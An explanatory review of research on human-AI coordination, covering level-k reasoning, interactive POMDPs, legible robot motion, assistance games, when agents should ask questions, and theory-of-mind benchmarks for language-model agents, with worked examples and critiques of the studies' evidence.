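*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that needs only these three levels. A person and an AI agent need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire, so each has to fetch one. They can watch each other but cannot talk. Suppose the person is 3 steps from the hydrant and 4 from the extinguisher, while the AI is 2 steps from the hydrant and 8 from the extinguisher.

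At level 0, the person and the AI both head for their nearest tool, the hydrant. A level-1 AI expects the person to go to the hydrant, so it makes the long trip to the extinguisher, and they are ready after 8 steps. A level-2 AI expects the person to assume that it will go to the hydrant, and therefore to fetch the extinguisher herself. The AI can then take the hydrant, and they are ready after 4 steps.

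| | AI at level 0 (hydrant) | AI at level 1 (extinguisher) | AI at level 2 (hydrant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person at level 0 (hydrant)** | No extinguisher | Ready after 8 steps | No extinguisher |
| **Person at level 1 (extinguisher)** | Ready after 4 steps | No hydrant | Ready after 4 steps |
| **Person at level 2 (hydrant)** | No extinguisher | Ready after 8 steps | No extinguisher |

Reasoning more deeply about the other agent does not always lead to better results. Two level-1 agents both go for the extinguisher, and two level-2 agents do no better than two agents that do not reason about each other. A level-2 AI does well with a level-1 person but badly with a level-0 person.

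The table assumes that both choose before either moves. If the person can watch the AI, she may set off for the hydrant, see the AI step towards it too, and turn round after wasting a step or two. The AI then need not guess what she expects, because its first step can change her expectation. This works only if she is watching and draws the right conclusion.

Each extra level of this kind takes little computation, because it adds only one planning problem, finding the best response to the level below. But a level-k agent is certain of its partner's level, and the basic model gives it no way to discover that it is wrong.

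### Beliefs about beliefs

Interactive POMDPs let an agent be unsure about its partner and learn. An ordinary POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem for an agent that cannot see the whole state. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and chooses actions that do well on average over that belief. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, add the other agent to the things the planner is unsure about:

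ISᵢ,ₗ = S × Mⱼ,ₗ₋₁

Here S is the set of physical states, and Mⱼ,ₗ₋₁ is the set of models that agent *i* considers possible for agent *j*. A model can include *j*'s rewards, what *j* can observe, and *j*'s beliefs. The number *l* is the depth of nesting. At depth 0, agent *i* has beliefs only about the physical world and treats *j*'s actions as noise. At depth 1, it also has beliefs about what *j* believes about the world. At depth 2, it has beliefs about what *j* believes about *i*'s beliefs.

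After every step, agent *i* takes each combination of state and model and works out what *j* would have done, how the world would have changed, what *j* would then have observed and how *j*'s beliefs would have shifted. Agent *i* gives more weight to the combinations that fit its own observations.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example is a game with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and opening the other gains 10. An agent can open a door or give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. An agent that looks only one turn ahead should open a door once it is more than 90 per cent sure where the tiger is. It is 85 per cent sure after one growl and 97 per cent sure after two from the same side.

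Now a second agent plays at the same time, with the same hearing accuracy and payoffs. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random place. Each agent can tell with 90 per cent accuracy whether the other's door creaked. Suppose the first agent hears two growls from the left, and a creak along with the second. If it assumes that the other agent acts at random, opening each door 10 per cent of the time, the creak makes it 70 per cent likely that the tiger has just moved. The first growl is then probably out of date, and the agent is a little under 90 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left, so it keeps listening.

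An agent that models the other's beliefs concludes instead that the creak must have been a mistake. The other has heard only one growl and cannot be more than 85 per cent sure, so it would not have risked opening a door. The agent can therefore safely open the door on the right. A turn later, the same creak would be good evidence that the other had opened a door, because by then it would have heard two growls, which agree about three times in four.

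This kind of reasoning takes a lot of computation. If an agent considers up to M models at each level, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that planning at depth *l* requires solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is roughly 10 at depth 1, 100 at depth 2 and 1,000 at depth 3. Each POMDP is already hard to solve, and if the game has no fixed end, no program can solve them all exactly. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) uses random sampling to approximate the solutions.

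An agent that uses a fixed number of nested models may fail to predict a partner who reasons more deeply. Removing the limit does not help, because a perfectly rational agent would have to model the other agent's model of itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the resulting impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, two results about the limits of self-reference. In practice, agents have to settle for one or two layers of nesting.

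### Actions that are easy to read

An agent that expects to be watched can choose actions that give its goal away. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. A movement is predictable if it is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently. The journal version of the work, by Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, scores the two as follows:

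predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ))

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here ξ is the path, and C(ξ) is the cost the observer assigns to it, such as its length. G* is the true goal, and P is the probability that an observer using inverse planning would assign to G* after seeing the path up to time *t*. The weight f(t), usually the time remaining, is larger early on, so a path scores well if it reveals the goal soon.

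On the A/B grid, left and up are equally good first steps for someone who wants A, but only left reveals the goal. If she goes left twice and then up twice, the probability that her goal is A is 88, 98, 99 and 99 per cent after each step. If she goes up twice and then left twice, it is 50, 50, 88 and 98 per cent. With weights of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four steps, the first route has a legibility of 0.93 and the second 0.56. The first route is more legible and just as predictable, since both are four steps long.

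An agent usually has to give up some efficiency to make its intention clear to an observer. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a robot arm reaching for one of two neighbouring objects would be most predictable if it moved in a straight line, but for much of the way an observer couldn't tell which object it was reaching for. Curving away from the other object early makes the path longer but the target clearer.

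Dragan and Srinivasa tested this online with 432 people, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human reaching for an object. Some rated how well the movement matched what they had expected, and others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. People who saw the legible movement scored higher on a combined measure of speed and accuracy, 6.75 against 5.73, where random guessing would score 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation between people.

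The predictable movement matched expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, they got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big it would have to go round the other object, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. Both scores depend on C, the observer's idea of a sensible movement, and people do not seem to agree on what is sensible for an unfamiliar robot.

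With two goals, the formula's score can also keep rising as the path bends further away from the wrong one. Real observers eventually decide that the robot is broken or going somewhere else, which the formula misses because it considers only the listed goals. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore cap the cost of the path in *Generating Legible Motion*. They report that legibility to real users rose within this cap, and that beyond it people became significantly less confident about what the robot was doing. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes the same trade-off between legibility and cost for sequences of actions.

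An assistant has the further difficulty that it may have no goal of its own to reveal. A robot arm that helps someone reach for a cup acts on a guess about which cup she wants. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes that the robot show her that guess through its movements, and signal its confidence by how much control it takes. She can then correct it before it reaches for the wrong cup. If movement alone cannot resolve the uncertainty, *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that the robot give way or ask.

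### What people make of an AI's movements

Yu and colleagues tested whether an AI works better with people if its designers take into account how people will interpret its behavior. Their three main experiments involved 890 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and used an eight-by-eight grid with two players and four goals. Each player could reach one star and one triangle. The pair scored if both went to the same shape within 20 moves, and got nothing if they chose different shapes or collided.

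The model of a person has two parts. The level-0 part is a neural network that has learned from recorded games how people move, including their detours and mistakes. The level-1 part assumes that people interpret an AI's moves as if the AI moved like the people in those games. It uses inverse planning, with the learned network, π, in place of the noisily rational model. The AI uses this part to estimate which goal the person thinks the AI has.

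In the first experiment, 190 people each played 30 games with an AI partner, and the researchers told them which goal to aim for. The network correctly predicted 79 per cent of the moves of people it had not been trained on. A model that assumed people always take the shortest path was right for 45 per cent. Some of this second model's errors may be due to people getting out of the AI's way, since the same assumption was right 71 per cent of the time in a smaller grid with only one player.

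In the second experiment, 300 people watched short sequences of four to eight moves and guessed each player's goal. When the AI took the shortest path or imitated human movement, people guessed correctly only 55 to 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Yu and colleagues then trained other agents with a bonus for moves that would lead the belief model to infer the right goal. People guessed these agents' goals correctly significantly more often, especially when the belief model assumed human-like movement instead of shortest paths.

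The size of the bonus depends on log π(a | s, g), the log of how likely the move is for someone with that goal. This alone would not make an agent legible. On the A/B grid, someone who wants A steps left or up with probability 47 per cent each, so both moves would earn the same bonus. Left is favoured because the belief model must also infer the right goal, which it cannot yet do after a step up. Dragan and colleagues' score avoids the problem by using the probability of the goal given the move.

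The third experiment tested cooperation by comparing an agent trained with a partner that follows the full belief model to four others. One had trained with the level-0 model of human movement, one by self-play, one by Fictitious Co-Play and one with Maximum Entropy Population-based Training, a similar method that makes the partners more varied. The table shows their scores with two kinds of simulated person over 10,000 layouts.

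| Simulated person | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum Entropy | Level-0 model | Belief model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores what the AI is doing | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Infers the AI's goal and responds | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

As in the fire example, expecting the other side to infer the agent's intentions helps only when the other side is doing so. Wrongly expecting this hurt performance much more in the smaller grid. With a simulated person who ignored the AI, the agent trained with the belief model scored 0.46 and the one trained with the level-0 model scored 0.76.

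Real people were closer to the second row. Yu and colleagues assigned 400 people to the five agents for 30 games each, and those with the belief-trained agent did significantly better than any other group. That agent also did best in a separate test with 300 people in the smaller grid. Two layouts suggest how. In one, the belief-trained agent moved upwards at the start, showing that its goal was the star, and 10 of 12 people went to the star too. The self-play agent moved down, which was consistent with either goal, and only 5 of 13 people chose the same goal as the agent. In the other layout, most of the agents waited until the person had shown a preference, and the belief-trained agent did about as well as the self-play one. Yu and colleagues picked these layouts as illustrations, so the counts are weak evidence of how often signalling makes the difference.

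### Showing people the next move

A designer can also leave the agent unchanged and show people what it is likely to do next. This is useful when the agent is a neural network that chooses one action at a time and has no plan to display. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to predict such an agent's next three actions from the last ten steps of play. They trained it on recordings of the agent playing *Overcooked* with a copy of itself and with partners of varying skill. During a game, the display showed the predicted actions as a trail of arrows in front of the agent.

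The researchers divided 87 people into three groups, which saw real predictions, random predictions or no predictions. Everyone played two 80-second games in each of five kitchens, one with a self-play agent and one with an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play. Real predictions significantly raised scores in the first four kitchens and made people feel better able to tell what the agent would do next. Random predictions did neither, so the benefit did not come simply from having arrows on the screen.

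The display made no difference in the fifth kitchen, called Clear Division, where one player can fill the pots at the top while the other serves the soup, and their routes hardly cross. Most pairs settled into this arrangement without help. In games with people there, the network correctly predicted 78 per cent of the self-play agent's actions and 83 per cent of the other agent's. In a kitchen called Matrix, the display helped even though the network got only 60 per cent of the self-play agent's actions right, so poor predictions don't explain the result in Clear Division. Knowing the partner's next move seems to matter most when there are several sensible ways to divide the work or get past each other.

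But everyone also played Clear Division last, after eight games with the same two agents, and may have learned the agents' habits by then. Varying the order of the kitchens would have separated the two explanations.

The regress also arises with this kind of display, because the arrows change what the person does and the agent reacts to the person. Displaying a prediction can therefore make it wrong. The network learned from games in which no partner had seen arrows. It was less accurate with people than with programs in seven of ten comparisons, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because people are more varied and more random. The arrows may also have contributed, but the comparison does not measure their effect.

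### Whether people reason this way

Yu and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt that people infer goals as the belief model assumes. In another test, 200 people watched a single agent in the smaller grid and guessed which of two goals it had. The belief model matched 58 per cent of their answers, and a version that assumed shortest paths matched 50 per cent. Predicting that people would always guess correctly would have matched 59 per cent. The belief model was also overconfident. Its average penalty for wrong probabilities was 0.75, whereas giving each goal a probability of 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.69 (assuming natural logarithms, as is usual).

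So the agent that worked best with people had trained with a rather poor model of what they think. Perhaps a rough model is enough to teach an agent to commit early and visibly, and people then adjust to it. Yu and colleagues did not include a useful comparison, an agent rewarded only for committing early, with no model of anyone's beliefs. They have better evidence that people respond to the AI's movements in some way. In the third experiment, their model predicted 73 per cent of people's moves when it accounted for what people might have inferred about the AI, and 61 per cent when it assigned people a random goal.

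Levels also may not be a fixed trait of a person. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) fitted a level-k model with noisy choices to people's decisions in many different games. The model fitted much better when the amount of noise could vary from game to game, because the best response is much harder to see in some games than in others. People also tended to take longer over games that the paper's index rated as more complex, although the correlation was weak (0.21). A robot that has measured how reliably someone reasons in an easy kitchen should therefore not assume the same β in a confusing one.

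People may also assume that a machine reasons at a different level than a person does. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) had the same people play a guessing game against other people and against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude v2. Each player picks a number, and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the range is 0 to 100 and the fraction is two-thirds, a level-0 player picks 50 on average, a level-1 player picks 33 and a level-2 player picks 22, and unlimited reasoning leads to 0. The participants treated the language models differently from human opponents, expecting them to be rational and cooperative. Both models are now several generations old, and expectations have probably changed since. In the fire example, if the person thinks the AI reasons one level higher than it does, she will expect it to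 go for the extinguisher, and both of them will arrive at the hydrant.

People are likely to revise whatever they assume at first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats people's behaviour and beliefs as stable, although long exposure to an AI may change how people interpret its actions. Experience could make inference unnecessary. After a few fires in which the AI took the hydrant, the person can go straight to the extinguisher without watching the AI, until an update changes what it does. Experience could also change what people infer from an action. Someone who has learned that a robot always signals its goal would expect it to step left for A and right for B on the A/B grid, so if it steps up, she may conclude that neither is its goal.

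## Stating intentions, asking about them and testing for them

A robot that cannot tell a person's goal from her movements can ask her. But questions interrupt her, and a robot that asks about every step may hinder her more than it helps. The robot therefore needs a way to decide which questions justify an interruption.

### When a question is worth asking

On the A/B grid, one step left made the observer 88 per cent sure that the woman wanted A. Suppose the observer is a robot that can help her once it knows her goal. Correct help is worth 1, wrong help costs 10, asking costs 0.2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the robot's best guess is right, helping at once is worth

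p · 1 − (1 − p) · 10 = 11p − 10

With the unrounded *p* of 0.8808, this comes to −0.31. Helping now is worse than doing nothing, even though the robot is probably right, because one mistake cancels ten successes. The robot should ask instead, because if she answers truthfully, it can give the right help for certain, which is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Helping without asking beats doing nothing only when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. It beats asking only when 11*p* − 10 is greater than 0.8, so *p* must be above 98.18 per cent. After a second step to the left, the robot would be 98.20 per cent sure, and helping would beat asking by about 0.002.

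Asking wastes the 0.2 if no answer would change what the robot does. For example, the robot doesn't need to ask whether the table is for family or guests if it should fetch glasses either way.

People also mishear questions and give careless answers, and an agent with other interests may lie. If the woman's answer is right 95 per cent of the time, asking is worth about 0.58. If she says A, the robot becomes 99 per cent sure of A and helps. If she says B, the robot is only 72 per cent sure of B, because her step left is still evidence for A, so it should do nothing or ask again.

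### Assistance games

The robot in this calculation treats the woman's gains, losses and interruptions as its own. An assistance game builds this into the definition of the problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a Markov game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ, which describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior over it.

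An assistance game differs from giving the robot whatever reward function it infers from the human's behaviour. A robot that watched her in the morning and adopted her reward function would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game it tries to get coffee for her, so it has a reason to find out how she likes it. Neither player is rewarded directly for teaching or learning. The human teaches because a better-informed robot increases the reward for both of them, and the robot asks questions for the same reason, if the game allows them.

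Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as she would if the robot were not there, so it does not account for teaching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where she keeps the spare packet, or what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example that the best demonstration can differ from the best way to do the task. A woman wants paperclips and staples, and her reward is

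θ · paperclips + (1 − θ) · staples

The robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. It watches her make two items, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so alone, she would make two staples. But the robot would then learn only that she prefers staples, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she is almost indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

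In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

They also compared the two kinds of demonstration on a simulated grid with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. In one layout, the demonstrator that ignored the robot went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The teaching demonstrator also visited the other good area. Robots that learned from teaching demonstrations lost significantly less reward when they later acted alone. The demonstrators were programs, and the teaching one knew how the robot learned, so the experiment shows what good teaching could achieve but not how well people teach.

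Assistance games are also easier to solve than most games with private information. Only the human's knowledge of θ is private, so the two players' problem reduces to a single POMDP, and the robot can choose its actions using only the current state and its posterior over θ. The POMDP can still be large. With 1,000 physical states and 20 possible goals, it has 20,000 hidden states.

These results assume that the human knows exactly what she wants and that it never changes. They also assume that both players see the whole state and each other's actions, and that both know the robot's prior. To reach the best joint solution, the players must also agree beforehand on how each will behave, including what her actions will mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such an agreement.

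The main objection is that a wrong model of the human can remove the benefit. Suppose θ is 0.1, so the woman much prefers staples, but she makes one of each out of habit. The robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, when 90 staples would have been worth 81. It would have done the same if it had seen nothing. She could also make two paperclips because she expects the robot to make whatever she leaves out. The robot would then make 90 more paperclips, worth only 9, and she would have done better with a robot that ignored her.

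A robot that expects efficient demonstrations will misread someone who is trying to teach it, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to do just that. When they varied how reliably the robot expected the demonstrator to choose good actions, it did best at a middle setting. At either extreme, too many reward functions predicted the same behaviour, so the demonstrator could not show which one was hers.

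In *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025) object that assistance games do not explicitly model intentions at more than one level. A person may choose a sensible next subtask and carry it out clumsily, or the reverse, so the paper's model of the human has one rationality parameter for choosing subtasks and another for individual actions. The agent never asks the person anything, because Lin and colleagues consider explicit feedback impractical in emergencies, when people may answer late or not at all. It plans using its current probabilities for the person's subtask.

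### Testing how someone reacts

Drivers cannot usually ask each other questions, but they can edge forward and see how others react. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, programmed a simulated car to do this to find out whether another driver is attentive or distracted, rather than where she is going. If the car stays where it is, both kinds of driver may behave alike, so it cannot tell them apart. If it moves slightly into her path, an attentive driver is likely to react and a distracted one may not.

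To choose its move, the car predicts how each kind of driver would respond and how far the response would reduce its uncertainty. It measures uncertainty as entropy:

H(b) = −∑ b(φ) · log b(φ)

Here φ is the driver's state, and b(φ) is the probability the car assigns to it. Entropy is 0 when one state has probability 1, and 0.69 when two states are equally likely. Suppose that when the car edges forward, an attentive driver would slow down 90 per cent of the time and a distracted one 20 per cent. If the car starts at even odds, it will assign an 82 per cent probability to the driver being attentive if she slows, and an 89 per cent probability to her being distracted if she doesn't. The average entropy falls to 0.42. The car's reward is the drop in entropy plus a weighted reward for driving well, which includes avoiding collisions.

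Eight people drove in a simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. To test whether they were paying attention, a self-driving car drifted towards their lane, braked in front of them or edged into a junction. It identified both attentive and distracted drivers more accurately than a car that only watched. If a distracted driver kept driving towards the junction, the self-driving car stopped and sometimes reversed to make room.

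The study is small, and Sadigh and colleagues say they have not tested whether people accept being probed. They also assume that the driver's state stays fixed, but a cautious driver may become aggressive when a car pushes in, so the test would change the state it was meant to measure.

Another weakness of the entropy reward is that the car receives it for reducing uncertainty even when the answer would not affect its driving. A car that will turn off before the junction gains nothing by finding out whether the driver there is attentive, but it would still receive the reward for doing so. The value-of-asking calculation avoids this problem because it counts only the improvement in what the robot does next.

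Sadigh and colleagues suggest using the same method to find out someone's goal. An assistive robot could deliberately start towards one goal and see whether the user objects. In the kitchen, the robot might reach for a glass and watch the woman's reaction. This could work well if she can easily stop the robot, but not if it has already poured the wine.

### Messages about several future steps

Partners on a long task can also tell each other what they want over the next several steps. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) study this in *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*, using what they call a shared-control game. In the board game *Gnomes at Night*, two players move one token through a maze. They have different sets of walls, and each player sees only their own set and can move the token only where those walls allow. One player at a time has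 control and can make several moves before handing over. In their version, both players know where the token has to go.

A player can mark a series of squares for the partner to move the token through. Chen and colleagues call these marks an intent, although they are a request to the partner, not a statement of what the sender will do.

Their agent, IntentMCTS, takes the request into account when it plans. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible sequences of moves, partly at random, and concentrates on the ones that turn out well. Reaching the goal earns 100 and each step costs 1. If the partner has marked *m* squares, the agent also gets a bonus for moving the token to the *i*-th of them:

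bonus = λ^(m − i)

The last square earns a bonus of 1, and earlier squares earn less, depending on λ, which is between 0 and 1. No bonus exceeds the penalty for a step, so a request can reduce a route's net penalty, but wandering never yields a net gain.

Suppose the partner marks a four-step route, and the agent sees a two-step shortcut to the last square. Each step has a reward of −1 and the last square earns a bonus of 1, so the shortcut is worth −2 + 1 = −1, ignoring the small discount on later rewards. With λ at 0.5, the marked route earns bonuses of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so it is worth −4 + 1.875 = −2.125 and the agent takes the shortcut. With λ at 0.9, the marked route is worth about −0.56, so the agent follows it. A higher λ therefore makes the agent more obedient.

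The agent learns about the partner's walls from the partner's moves, not from these messages. A move the partner makes is strong evidence that the way is open, but a move it never makes is weak evidence of a wall, since the partner may not have tried it.

In the user study, 18 university students played three games with each of three agents, so each agent played 54 games. Chen and colleagues report that IntentMCTS had an 18.52 per cent higher success rate than a heuristic agent that followed the shortest path it could find, and a 5.56 per cent higher rate than an agent that used one-step requests. These figures are percentage points, equivalent to 10 and 3 more wins out of 54, because no whole numbers of wins would give both as relative increases.

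IntentMCTS's advantage over the one-step agent was three games, which could easily be due to chance. The median game with IntentMCTS was 11.5 steps shorter than with the one-step agent but only 1.5 steps shorter than with the heuristic agent. People also rated IntentMCTS as less frustrating and more satisfying than either of the other agents.

It is unclear how much of this came from the longer messages, because the one-step agent used requests only to break ties between moves that its search rated equally, while IntentMCTS built them into the search. Simulations in which both versions received a bonus give a fairer comparison. Games took 44.2 steps on average when the bonus covered the whole request and 46.3 when it covered only the first square.

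Some participants invented another use for the marks: when walls enclosed the token, they marked the squares around it to show that they were stuck. A person might have understood, but the agent could only treat the marks as places to go. Ordinary language, which coding agents use with one another, would have let participants say they were stuck, but it also leaves more room for misunderstanding.

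### Instructions that leave something out

People often leave out whatever they think the listener can work out. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tests whether language models can fill in the missing part. Its Instruction Inference task uses mazes of keys, locked doors and gems adapted from work by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. A simulated person walks part of the way towards a gem and then asks for help. The agent has to work out which gem she wants and plan what each of them should do.

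Eight of the 20 requests are clear, six leave out necessary information and six have more than one plausible meaning. In one scenario, the person stands by a red door and asks for "a red key for this door". Two red doors block the way to her gem, so she needs two keys. In another, she asks for "the red key" when there are two, one of them behind a locked blue door. She is walking towards a blue key as she speaks, which suggests that she will unlock the blue door herself and wants the red key that the agent can reach now. Only 56 per cent of people identified her goal in that scenario.

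The table shows how often each model identified the goal. The 52 people who took the test, each answering ten of the scenarios, were right 80 per cent of the time.

| Model | Nearly the same briefing as people | Seven worked examples and extra rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |

Saad and colleagues conclude that the first two models performed comparably to people when given the worked examples. But people received neither those examples nor the extra rules, one of which told the model to infer the desired gem from the person's movements. When the models got a briefing close to the one people received, all three scored lower than people did. The models are also well behind today's strongest ones, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

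Even 85 per cent may be too low for acting without asking. If a robot were 85 per cent sure of the goal, with the payoffs in the A/B example, unasked help would have an expected value of −0.65. The test did not allow questions, though asking "One key or two?" would have resolved the uncertainty in the first example.

The models were poor judges of whether a request was unclear. They also had to label each request as clear or unclear, and the reported scores imply that GPT-4o, with the shorter briefing, called all 20 unclear. With the worked examples, it still called 17 unclear, including five of the eight clear ones. A robot that used these labels to decide when to ask would ask about nearly every request, including many it had already understood.

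### Asking only when the answer matters

Fang, Lin and colleagues use a different test in *Uncertainty Mitigation and Intent Inference* (2026). Their search-and-rescue drone asks about an obstacle only if the answer could change its route. It first works out its best route for each combination of passable and impassable obstacles. It then ignores any obstacle that never affects the choice and calculates which questions about the rest would settle the route at the lowest expected cost.

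In their simulations, each round of questions carries a penalty of 10, plus 1 for every obstacle it covers. Asking about two obstacles together therefore adds 12. Asking about one first adds 11, and another 11 if the drone still needs the second answer. Asking separately gives a lower average penalty only if the first answer makes the second question unnecessary more than ten times in eleven. In one example, fire, smoke and a net may block the drone's possible routes. The drone asks about the fire and smoke first and leaves the net for later, because the fire is probably impassable and, if it is, the net is less likely to matter.

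They also flew a real drone in a room with boxes, a net and a mannequin as the injured person, using three spoken commands. Two of the commands told it to fetch medicine from a box but did not specify which one. A drone that never asked went to the nearest box, which was an obstacle, and completed one of the three missions. A drone that asked about every uncertainty completed all three, with an average of 2.7 questions. The selective drone also completed all three but averaged 1.3 questions, because it did not ask about obstacles that were not in its way. Three flights per method are too few to establish a success rate.

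With this method, the drone still asks more questions than it would under the value-of-asking calculation. It keeps asking until only one route remains, without weighing the burden of a question against that of a slightly longer flight. It would ask about the net even if it could avoid the net by flying an extra metre.

The same system can also infer which task a person is heading for from her position and direction, but in a separate mode that asks no questions. There it changes its own task only if it gives its guess about hers a probability of at least 50 per cent. That threshold makes sense if a wrong guess does about as much harm as a right one does good, as may be the case when a mistake means only a short detour. It would be far too low if the harm were ten times the good. Fang and colleagues plan to combine the modes, so that the drone would ask when the person's movements left her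 task too uncertain.

Two of the researchers behind the drone argue more broadly for selective communication in a short position paper, *Communication-as-Control* (Imani and Lan, 2026). They argue that members of a large drone team should first infer each other's intentions from behaviour, and send messages only when the remaining uncertainty affects a joint decision. If every drone instead reports to every other, the number of messages grows much faster than the team. Ten drones send 90 messages per round, and 100 drones send 9,900.

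They also want messages to go only to the teammates who need them, so agents still have to infer their teammates' intentions. A drone that finds a blocked street should warn the drones that were going to use it, so it first has to work out where the others are going.

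## How well language-model agents model their partners

A language model can describe another agent's beliefs correctly and then fail to use them when it acts. Suppose a kitchen robot uses up the last of the milk while its owner is out shopping. If asked whether she knows the milk has run out, the robot may correctly say no, but still not message her to buy more. Researchers call the ability to answer the question literal theory of mind, and the ability to act on the answer functional theory of mind. Most tests of language models have measured only literal theory of mind.

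### Answering questions and acting on the answers

Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities on the same tasks in *EnactToM*, a benchmark of 300 tasks in a simulated 3D home, nearly all for two or three agents. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, knows facts that the others do not, and can send only a few messages. An attempt counts as a functional success if every object is where it should be at the end. The literal score is based on the agents' answers to questions they are then asked about each other's knowledge, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in.

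Agents can also fail because they handle objects badly or get lost. To reduce this problem, the researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when every agent knew every secret. They gave agents twice as many turns and messages in the real test as in this check.

Seven models attempted each task three times. The table shows average success on single attempts, in per cent, for a standard and a hard set of tasks.

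| Model | Standard: acting | Standard: answering | Hard: acting | Hard: answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

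Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model completed any hard task in all three attempts, although the models averaged 45 per cent on the questions. The 45 per cent, however, is for single attempts, on which the models averaged 5 per cent on the tasks. When success in all three attempts is required, the averages are 0 per cent on the tasks and 16 per cent on the questions. The gap between tasks and questions is large by either measure.

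On the standard set, however, there is no average gap between answering and acting, and both Gemini models acted better than they answered. How the researchers made the hard set may explain part of the difference between the sets. A program wrote new tasks after seeing examples of old ones. For the hard set, 90 per cent of those examples were tasks that models had failed, compared with 80 per cent for the standard set. This favours tasks that are hard to carry out, but not questions that are hard to answer, and the average score for answering more than doubled on the hard set. The hard set therefore shows that performance at answering and acting can differ, but not how often it would in an ordinary home. The percentages also imply that each set contained only 40 tasks in this comparison.

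Juneja and colleagues read 40 failed attempts and attributed 37 of them to agents' poor handling of who knew what. In one, three agents had to put a picture frame in a particular kitchen cabinet, and each could send one message. The only agent that knew which cabinet was right could not enter the kitchen, and it spent 15 turns on other jobs before telling anyone. Meanwhile, a teammate guessed a cabinet and sent the third agent there with the frame, and the correction came too late. The agent that knew the right cabinet could have foreseen that a teammate who hadn't been told would have to guess.

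In eight of the 40 attempts, an agent did a physical task but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know had found out. For example, one agent opened a fridge and told nobody. This lapse may not have caused the failure, because the functional score depends only on the state of the house. Failing to tell a teammate lowers the score only if it leads someone to do the wrong thing.

### Two coding agents in one codebase

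Coding agents can usually send each other as many messages as they like, unlike the agents in *EnactToM*, which had very few and had to choose them well. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent adds a different feature to its own copy of the same code. It sees only the description of its own feature but can message its partner at any time. A program then merges the two copies and runs the tests for both features.

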